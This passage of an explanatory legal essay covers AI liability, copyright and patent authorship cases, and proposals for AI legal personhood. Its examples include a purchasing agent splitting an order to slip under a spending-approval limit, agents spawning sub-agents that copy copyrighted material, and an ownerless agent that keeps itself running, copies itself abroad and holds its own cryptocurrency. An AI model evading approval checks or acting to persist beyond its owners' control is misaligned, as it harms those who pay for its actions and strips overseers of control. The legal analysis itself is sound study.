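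Strict liability would not help the firm. The Consumer Protection Act probably doesn't cover standalone software, and neither the Act nor the EU directive compensates a company for a bad purchase. The result could be different if someone were hurt, for example if one of the chairs collapsed under an employee and the manager would have recognised it as a model its maker had recalled.

| Legal basis | The firm's £24,000 loss | The employee's injury |
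|---|---|---|
| Negligence by Version B's developer | Possible, if the developer assumed responsibility for approvals and tested too little | Difficult, because the approval limit was there to control spending |
| Employer's duty to provide a safe system of work | Not relevant | A likely basis for a claim against the firm |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | No claim | A claim against the maker of the chair, but probably not against Version B's developer |
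| EU Product Liability Directive | No claim | A claim against the maker of the chair, and against the developer only if Version B was itself unsafe and this caused the injury |

If the employee sued the developer in California, the developer could not defend itself by saying that Version B had split the order autonomously. It could still argue that nobody would expect a missed spending approval to lead to a broken chair, and it would probably win.

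## Authorship and invention when a human only gives instructions

If an AI system only carries out people's instructions, those people should presumably get the credit for what it makes as well as the blame for the harm it does. Courts and officials have to decide who gets the credit because a copyright needs an author and a patent needs an inventor. Nearly all of them require the author or inventor to be human, but they disagree about whether a person qualifies just by telling a system what to make.

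### Ideas and expression

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) concludes that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control for them to be authors of the output. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a person who asks for an elephant at sunset has supplied only an idea, and the system determines most of the expression.

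The Office drew on older disputes between people. In one, a non-profit organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, which the Office says did not make it an author. In another, a man who gave a printer exact directions for a set of maps was their author, because the printer did not change the substance of what he had expressed. Someone who has others carry out his work remains its author only if they do no more than "rote or mechanical transcription".

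To show how far prompts fall short of this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Gemini produced the cat but left out the highly detailed wood specified in the prompt. It also set the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the next time.

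The gaps in the first picture are good evidence that the user did not write its content, but the difference between the two pictures is weaker evidence. Users of the image generator Midjourney can fix the random seed and get nearly the same image each time, but this gives them no more control over the cat's face. Two human illustrators would also draw different cats from one description. The Office accepts that the issue is how much control a person has, not whether the outcome is predictable. The painter Jackson Pollock could not foresee where every drop would land, but he chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to apply them.

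Revising a prompt gives users more control than the US Copyright Office suggests when it compares the process to rolling dice again. Someone who sees a tabby and adds "grey Persian, facing left" has narrowed the range of likely pictures. But a customer who corrects a portrait painter's sketches also narrows the result, and the painter is still the author. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should count as authorship. The Office agrees that this could happen if systems gave users enough control. Its conclusion therefore depends on how well systems followed instructions in early 2025, and could become outdated.

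Users can already hold copyright in what they add themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the parts of an artist's drawing of a masked face with roses that remained visible in an AI-generated version. It also registered the text and arrangement of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the Midjourney images in it.

Jason Allen is challenging this approach in federal court in Colorado. He entered prompts and revisions into Midjourney at least 624 times, chose an image, edited it, and won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the picture as a whole. Its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen supplied ideas and picked a favourite, and that his effort is irrelevant. It adds that he could probably have registered his own changes if he had disclaimed Midjourney's part, and that the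 Office has registered thousands of works made using AI.

The case was still pending in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Courts defer to the Office on questions of fact, so a ruling against Allen might establish only that the Office's view of his prompting was reasonable. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a popular internet character that came from a far shorter exchange of seven prompts and may belong to nobody.

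### Thaler's machines

Allen says he is the author of his picture. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, has argued the opposite about his own machines. His system DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience) uses one neural network to generate variations on its training data and another to judge whether they are new and useful. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, report that its supposed inventions include a food container with a fractal wall and a flashing emergency beacon. Thaler applied for patents that named DABUS as the inventor.

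| Place | Outcome |
|---|---|
| South Africa | The patent office, which does not examine applications in substance, granted a patent in 2021 |
| Australia | A court accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the ruling in 2022 |
| European Patent Office | Its board of appeal refused in 2021 |
| United States | A federal appeals court refused in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023 |
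| United Kingdom | The Court of Appeal refused in 2021, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 2023 |

In the first Australian ruling, the court became the first in the world to recognise an AI system as an inventor. According to *Autonomous AI*, the ruling raised the question of whether such a system, rather than its human user, could be the responsible actor. Even if the ruling had stood, it would not have answered that question, because the name on a patent application does not determine who is liable when the invention hurts someone.

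The refusals settled who may be named as an inventor. They did not depend on whether DABUS had worked alone, because if only a natural person can be an inventor, an application that names a machine fails either way. Mukherjee and Chang think these cases were clear-cut only because no human took part in the inventing. More accurately, Thaler claimed that no human had. One could argue that Thaler was the inventor because he built DABUS, but the courts did not need to consider this.

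In a similar copyright case, Thaler tried to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author. His application said that an algorithm had created the picture "autonomously". In 2023 a federal court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, relying on Thaler's statement that he had played no part in using the AI to make the picture. An appeals court agreed in 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains that Thaler had waived the argument that he was the author himself, and that the ruling left open how much a person must contribute to count as an author.

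The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment. Knobbe Martens says this "essentially" applies the rule nationwide, but a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still consider the human authorship question later. Thaler had asked the Court about works without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a person, a description broad enough to include many pictures made by prompting.

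### A goal or a solution

In US patent law, an inventor is someone who conceives the invention. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) applies this test whether or not anyone used AI. The inventor must have had a specific, settled idea of the solution, "not just a general goal or research plan". The guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, even when they generate ideas.

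Suppose a researcher asks a system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it returns one that nobody had thought of. The researcher began with only a goal. If a human colleague had proposed the molecule, the colleague would have a strong claim to be an inventor. Calling the system a tool rules it out as a competing inventor, but does not show that the researcher conceived the molecule. One could argue that she conceived it when she read and understood the answer, since the guidance lets inventors take information and ideas from others. But the Copyright Office rejects a similar theory, that people become authors by adopting what a machine produces.

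The question may seldom come up during examination, because the patent office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The Copyright Office instead asks applicants to disclaim what AI made. Under its previous guidance, from 2024, the patent office judged AI-assisted inventions by the factors courts use to identify joint inventors. The new guidance limits those factors to cases with several human contributors. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law has not changed and that the patent office is telling its examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

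### Courts that credit the person giving instructions

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in an AI-generated image. It held that the plaintiff's detailed prompts and repeated adjustments showed enough "intellectual investment", which is close to the argument Allen is making in Colorado. In 2019, a court in Shenzhen had protected an article written by Tencent's software, because Tencent's staff had chosen the data, templates and conditions that triggered the writing. But the same year, the Beijing Internet Court held that content that software had generated autonomously was not a work, because copyright protects only what natural persons create.

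All three rulings are based on whether there was a human contribution, so they do not support Thaler's claim that a machine can be an author. They differ from the US position on how much weight an instruction can have.

In British law, by contrast, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating a computer-generated work as its author, even if that person chose none of the expression. Legislators can therefore assign authorship by rule, much as they hold people to contracts that their software forms.

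### Owning the design and answering for the chair

Suppose a firm asks an AI agent to design a stacking chair. The agent produces a drawing and a new kind of joint, and the firm sells the chair without testing it. In the United States, the firm would probably have no copyright in the drawing and might struggle to name an inventor for the joint. If the joint breaks and injures a customer, the firm may still have to pay damages.

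The firm can complain that this is inconsistent. If the agent made so many of the choices that the design is not the firm's work, it seems unfair to treat the failure as the firm's doing. And if the agent is just a tool when somebody gets hurt, the firm should be able to claim the drawing as a photographer claims a photograph. Mukherjee and Chang think that rights and responsibility should go together. They object to creating a special right in AI output partly because it would be unclear who must warn the public about a dangerous product or recall it.

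But credit and blame depend on different conditions even when no machine is involved. A farmer who leaves a gate open may be to blame when his cattle trample a neighbour's crops, but he gets no credit as an artist if their tracks make an attractive pattern. The firm is liable because it sold an untested chair, and it could be liable in the same way if it had hired a freelance designer who kept the copyright.

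The comparison with employees also makes the law look more even-handed. An employer usually owns the copyright in what its staff write at work, but that rule requires a human author, just as vicarious liability requires a human wrongdoer. Neither rule, in its usual form, applies to AI. A firm's copyright in AI output then depends on any expression the firm itself added, and its liability depends on any care it failed to take.

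Finding an owner is also less necessary than finding someone to pay for an injury. The firm and everyone else can still use a drawing that has no author, but an injured customer bears the loss if nobody else pays.

It is fair to accuse people of inconsistency if they change their account of how an AI system works to suit the legal result they want. Someone who says users are liable for harm because AI only does what they tell it to cannot also deny them authorship because the AI made the creative choices. Similarly, an artist who claims that hundreds of prompts determined every detail of a picture can hardly plead lack of control if the picture defames someone.

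### Fluid agency

All of this assumes that one can tell what the person contributed and what the system did. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this is often impossible with AI agents. They say that such systems have "fluid agency" because an agent may take a different path each time, responds to earlier exchanges, and picks up its user's preferences. For instance, if a scholar has often asked about comparative constitutional law, a research agent may add foreign cases to a report without being asked. The idea could have come from the agent or from the scholar's earlier questions, and Mukherjee and Chang think that even a complete log would not settle which.

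Their solution, "functional equivalence", is to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent where nobody can separate them. They do not claim that people and machines have the same moral status, and the rights would go to people:

- In copyright, the law would presume that the person who directed the work is its author, if that person kept records and approved the result. Clear evidence that the system had worked without meaningful human direction would defeat the presumption.
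- In patents, the inventor would be whoever directed the search, checked the result and put it into practice, even if the AI supplied the crucial insight. In the United States this would need new legislation.
- For harm, developers of high-risk systems might be strictly liable, and organisations that deploy AI would have wider liability than now. Those that followed good practice could pay less, and compensation funds could cover widespread minor harm.

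The copyright proposal would spare users from proving where each phrase came from. But Mukherjee and Chang reject separate rules for separable and inseparable work because courts would first have to decide which kind of work they had. Their own presumption has the same problem, because courts could apply it only after deciding that reasonable record-keeping had failed to show who contributed what. Many cases will also be easier than the scholar's. For example, a log of the order for 500 chairs would show that Version B, not the employee, split the order.

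Even if a work's origin really is untraceable, that alone doesn't justify giving the user ownership, since leaving the work free for everyone would be just as easy to administer. Legislators choosing between the two need to know whether people would make fewer valuable works without ownership. Mukherjee and Chang warn that a special right in AI output could flood the market with cheap protected material. A presumption of ownership that users can obtain by keeping logs and approving the result might do the same.

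The proposal would also sometimes give credit and blame to different parties. A company that directs and deploys its own agent would get both. But someone who writes a novel at home with a commercial agent would own the copyright, while developers would bear much of the liability for what such agents do in high-risk fields.

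## Proposals to make AI systems legal agents or persons

AI systems lack legal personality, which means they cannot hold rights or duties or be sued. Legislators and judges who have considered the question have treated them as property. Some writers think this treatment will become harder to defend as AI systems do more without human direction, and propose giving them a legal status of their own.

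In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user asked for something lawful, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool. Tort law assumes that harm comes either from a person or from a tool that a person controls, and these agents fit neither category. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues that once people no longer make the real decisions, holding them responsible becomes a formality, and the law needs another category.

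Operational autonomy alone does not establish that an AI system should be a legal agent or person. It means that no person made a particular decision, but the law can still hold a person liable, just as it can make a dog's keeper pay for a bite without treating the dog as a legal person. A new legal status for AI is worth creating only if it makes harm less likely or compensation easier to get.

### What companies show

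A system does not have to govern itself to be a legal person, so having goals set by people does not disqualify an AI system. Brensing points out that a company can own property, make contracts, sue, and pursue goals for longer than any human life, and that none of this requires consciousness. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that can differ from one kind of legal person to another, and notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have received some form of it.

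*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. Fictional persons, such as companies, exist only because the law creates them. Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, exist independently of the law and have rights because of facts about their nature, such as their dignity. Personal autonomy is irrelevant to fictional personhood but might well matter to non-fictional personhood, since a right to freedom from slavery has to be based on some fact about the person who holds it.

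Unlike an AI system with legal personality and no staff, a company acts through people whom a court can fine or jail, and whose knowledge the court can attribute to the company, as in State Farm's case. Legislatures could make AI systems legal persons, as they have done with companies, but it might not work as well.

### Agency without personality

The most modest proposal is to treat an AI system as its user's legal agent. A human agent's authorised acts bind the person the agent works for. Mukherjee and Chang object that agency is a relationship between two legal persons who both consent to it, so an AI system cannot enter one. But legislators could give an AI system's acts the same legal consequences as an agent's without requiring an agency relationship.

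Roman law did something similar with slaves, who had no legal personality but often did business for their masters. If a slave acted on the master's direct orders, the master owed the whole debt. If the slave was managing a fund that the master had set aside, called a *peculium*, the master owed no more than the fund was worth.

Suppose a firm gives Version B, the trained purchasing agent, a fund of £20,000 and tells it to keep the office furnished. Version B orders chairs for £39,000. Under a rule modelled on the *peculium*, the supplier could recover £20,000 from the firm and would lose the other £19,000. If the firm had told Version B to buy those chairs, it would owe the full price. The rule limits the firm's liability, but it also gives the firm an incentive to keep its instructions vague and the fund small.

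Legislators could also apply the rules on employees to AI systems without any such cap. A firm would then be liable for its AI's mistakes as it is for its staff's, which would help victims in England, where nobody is vicariously liable for an AI. According to Brensing, the legal scholar Noam Kolt accepts that agency law is least useful where AI systems are fastest and most opaque. That is a serious problem for supervising an agent but a smaller one for deciding who pays, since employers already pay for mistakes they had no chance to see.

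### Conduct as evidence of human fault

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine an AI system's conduct as if it were an agent's, but only to find out which people were at fault. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction, because the court looks through the system to the people behind it. A company, by contrast, is an opaque fiction that can shield its owners. The court would examine three things:

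- The system's *goals* serve as evidence of intent. If developers rewarded a system for getting round copyright protection, they probably meant it to infringe. If they told it to maximise engagement at all costs, they may only have been reckless.
- Its *predictions* serve as evidence of what people could have foreseen. A developer whose system logged a warning can hardly say that nobody could have known of the danger.
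- Its *safeguards* show whether people took enough care. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss.

For instance, suppose adding up all orders to the same supplier would cost Version B's developer £200 per customer, and without this check each customer has a 5% chance of losing £24,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × £24,000 = £1,200, which is more than the £200 cost of the check, so leaving it out is careless.

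The approach suits cases where the design was at fault. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it. The car had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and pulled the car over as programmed. A court could ask why the designers let the car move before it had confirmed that no one was underneath.

A system's goals are less reliable evidence of what its makers wanted when it has learned the wrong goal. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent run past the coin would wrongly conclude that its makers wanted it to go right. Courts would therefore need the training records as well as evidence of the system's conduct. Mukherjee and Chang count reward functions and training data as evidence, so their method can handle this case if the developer has kept those records.

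They also suggest that developers could count as knowing about risks that appear in a model's training data. A large language model's training data covers almost every kind of harm, so this rule could make nearly every harm foreseeable. A warning that the system logged before it acted is much better evidence of what people could have known, but only if they had time to read it.

### A registered identity

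A person harmed by an AI agent may not know whose agent it was. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026) point out that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register in which every AI system is a legal *object* tied to at least one identified person. Software would check the agent's legal authority while the agent acts, and the person responsible could revoke that authority.

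Someone harmed by an agent would look it up in the register to find a person to sue, but whether that person has to pay would still depend on the ordinary rules of liability. The automatic checks would enforce only the rules people wrote for them. If the register said that Version B may not place an order of £10,000 or more, all five orders for 100 chairs would pass because each is below that limit.

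### Personality with assets or insurance

The stronger proposals would let victims sue the AI system itself. According to Brensing, Hadfield and Koh discuss this option and say an agent would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. Mukherjee and Chang describe a proposal by Alicia Lai that would require the system to carry insurance and make its human creators liable only for egregious conduct.

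Brensing would use company law instead. An AI system would operate through a company with a fixed purpose, which would be a subsidiary of a holding company that people control. The operating company would own assets and make contracts, and the holding company would be liable as a last resort. Because the legal person is the company and not the AI, Brensing can plan a trial under existing European law. The arrangement protects victims only if the holding company accepts the operating company's debts, because a parent company does not normally have to pay what its subsidiary owes.

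Full personality would go further and recognise some future systems as non-fictional persons. Alexander and colleagues think that treating advanced, humanlike systems as objects could make the law incoherent, for example if people tried to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. These reasons mainly concern rights and relationships, and they do little to show that victims would be better off.

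| Proposal | What happens after a harm | Who pays | Must the system govern itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rules | The victim sues the user or firm as if a human agent had acted | The user or firm, perhaps up to a fixed sum | No |
| Conduct as evidence | The court examines the system's goals, predictions and safeguards | The people at fault | No |
| Registered identity | The victim looks up who is responsible for the system | The registered person, if liable under other rules | No |
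| Limited personality | The victim sues the system or its company | The system's own assets, its insurer or a holding company | No |
| Full personality | The victim sues the system as they would a human being | The system, from its own assets | Probably, if its rights depend on its nature |

### Electronic persons and the case against them

In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Law Commission notes that experts in AI and other fields answered with an open letter calling legal personality for robots ethically and legally inappropriate. The European Commission did not adopt the idea. An EU expert group recommended in 2019 that existing natural or legal persons should bear the liability.

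Mukherjee and Chang summarise the two main objections that Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made to AI legal personhood in 2017. The first is that developers and owners would use the AI person to shield themselves from liability. The second is that no sanction would work, because a court cannot jail an AI system and the system may have no money beyond what its makers gave it.

Suppose a delivery robot with legal personality injures a cyclist, who wins £100,000 in damages. If the robot owns only £8,000, that is all the cyclist gets, and the company that profited from the robot pays nothing. Supporters of personality can reply that the robot should have to carry insurance, which would pay the cyclist in full. But legislators can require a robot's owner to insure it, as they do with cars, without making the robot a person.

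Another reply is that companies, too, can run out of money and cannot go to jail. Courts can sometimes make shareholders pay a company's debts, but this remedy is unreliable. Mukherjee and Chang cite a study in which courts granted it in about 40% of cases involving companies with few shareholders. Fines can also change a company's behavior, because its owners and managers don't want to lose money. The Law Commission mentions that liability might encourage AI systems themselves to develop safely. A developer could perhaps train a system to protect its bank balance, but it would be more direct to train it to avoid causing harm.

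The objections are therefore strong wherever there is a developer or owner to sue. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued over OpenAI's conduct in November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, which it can argue without treating the agents as legal persons.

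### Laws that rule personality out

The Law Commission does not recommend for or against giving AI systems legal personality. It said in 2025 that no current system was clearly advanced enough to warrant it, and that courts would still have to decide what standard of care to expect from an AI that is better than people at some things and worse at others. An AI person with limited liability would probably also need to be listed in a public register, as companies are.

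Several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, beginning with Idaho in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, recounts that the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. According to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in five other states by June. The Regulatory Review article calls such laws premature and too categorical, because they close the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues.

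Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI but preserves the status of existing companies, so it may not prevent an arrangement described by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which an algorithm controls a limited liability company. Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

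Pope Leo XIV (2026) gave a similar warning in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists and other experts on 30 October. He said that granting AI systems rights or legal personality risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving victims to face "a faceless entity". The warning applies well to Lai's proposal, under which careless developers would escape liability unless their conduct was egregious. It applies less to Brensing's if the people in charge of the holding company are easy to identify.

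Denying personality to AI does not settle which human should pay, or guarantee that there is one.

### Agents with no identifiable owner

The best argument for legal personality concerns AI agents for which no responsible person can be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the owner may have left no money, and the code may come from volunteers around the world whom nobody can trace. The victim would then have nobody to recover damages from, even if everything the agent did derived from instructions people once gave it.

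Leibo and colleagues compare an AI agent to a ship. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable address, such as a register entry or a cryptographic identity, so that a court could find it even if it had no owner. It would not need to be conscious or have all the rights of a human being.

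Alexander and colleagues interpret the ship cases differently. American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and against packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, but nobody concluded that wine or powders were legal persons. Naming property as the defendant lets a court decide what happens to it when its owner is absent or unknown. If Alexander and colleagues are right, a legislature could let courts seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a legal person.

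An AI agent whose owner dies may still have an owner, since a dead person's property normally passes to heirs or to the state. An heir who has never heard of the agent is not to blame for what it does, but a court could use the agent's earnings to compensate a victim.

A court may find it harder to seize those earnings than to decide who owns them. A ship must eventually enter a harbour, where a court can seize it, but an agent might keep copies of itself in several countries and hold cryptocurrency that only it can spend. Making the agent a legal person would not give a court access to that money. Registration might help more. If banks and hosting companies dealt only with registered agents, an agent that nobody answers for would struggle to pay for servers. Blycha and colleagues recommend that organisations admit only registered agents, but they acknowledge that some participants will stay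 outside the system and worry about unregistered agents that can copy themselves.

Even seizing all of the agent's assets may not fully compensate the victim. If the agent holds £6,000 and has caused £50,000 of damage, the victim is still £44,000 short, whether or not the agent is a legal person. To cover the shortfall, legislators could require developers to pay into a compensation fund, or require anyone who launches such an agent to buy insurance that lasts as long as the agent does.
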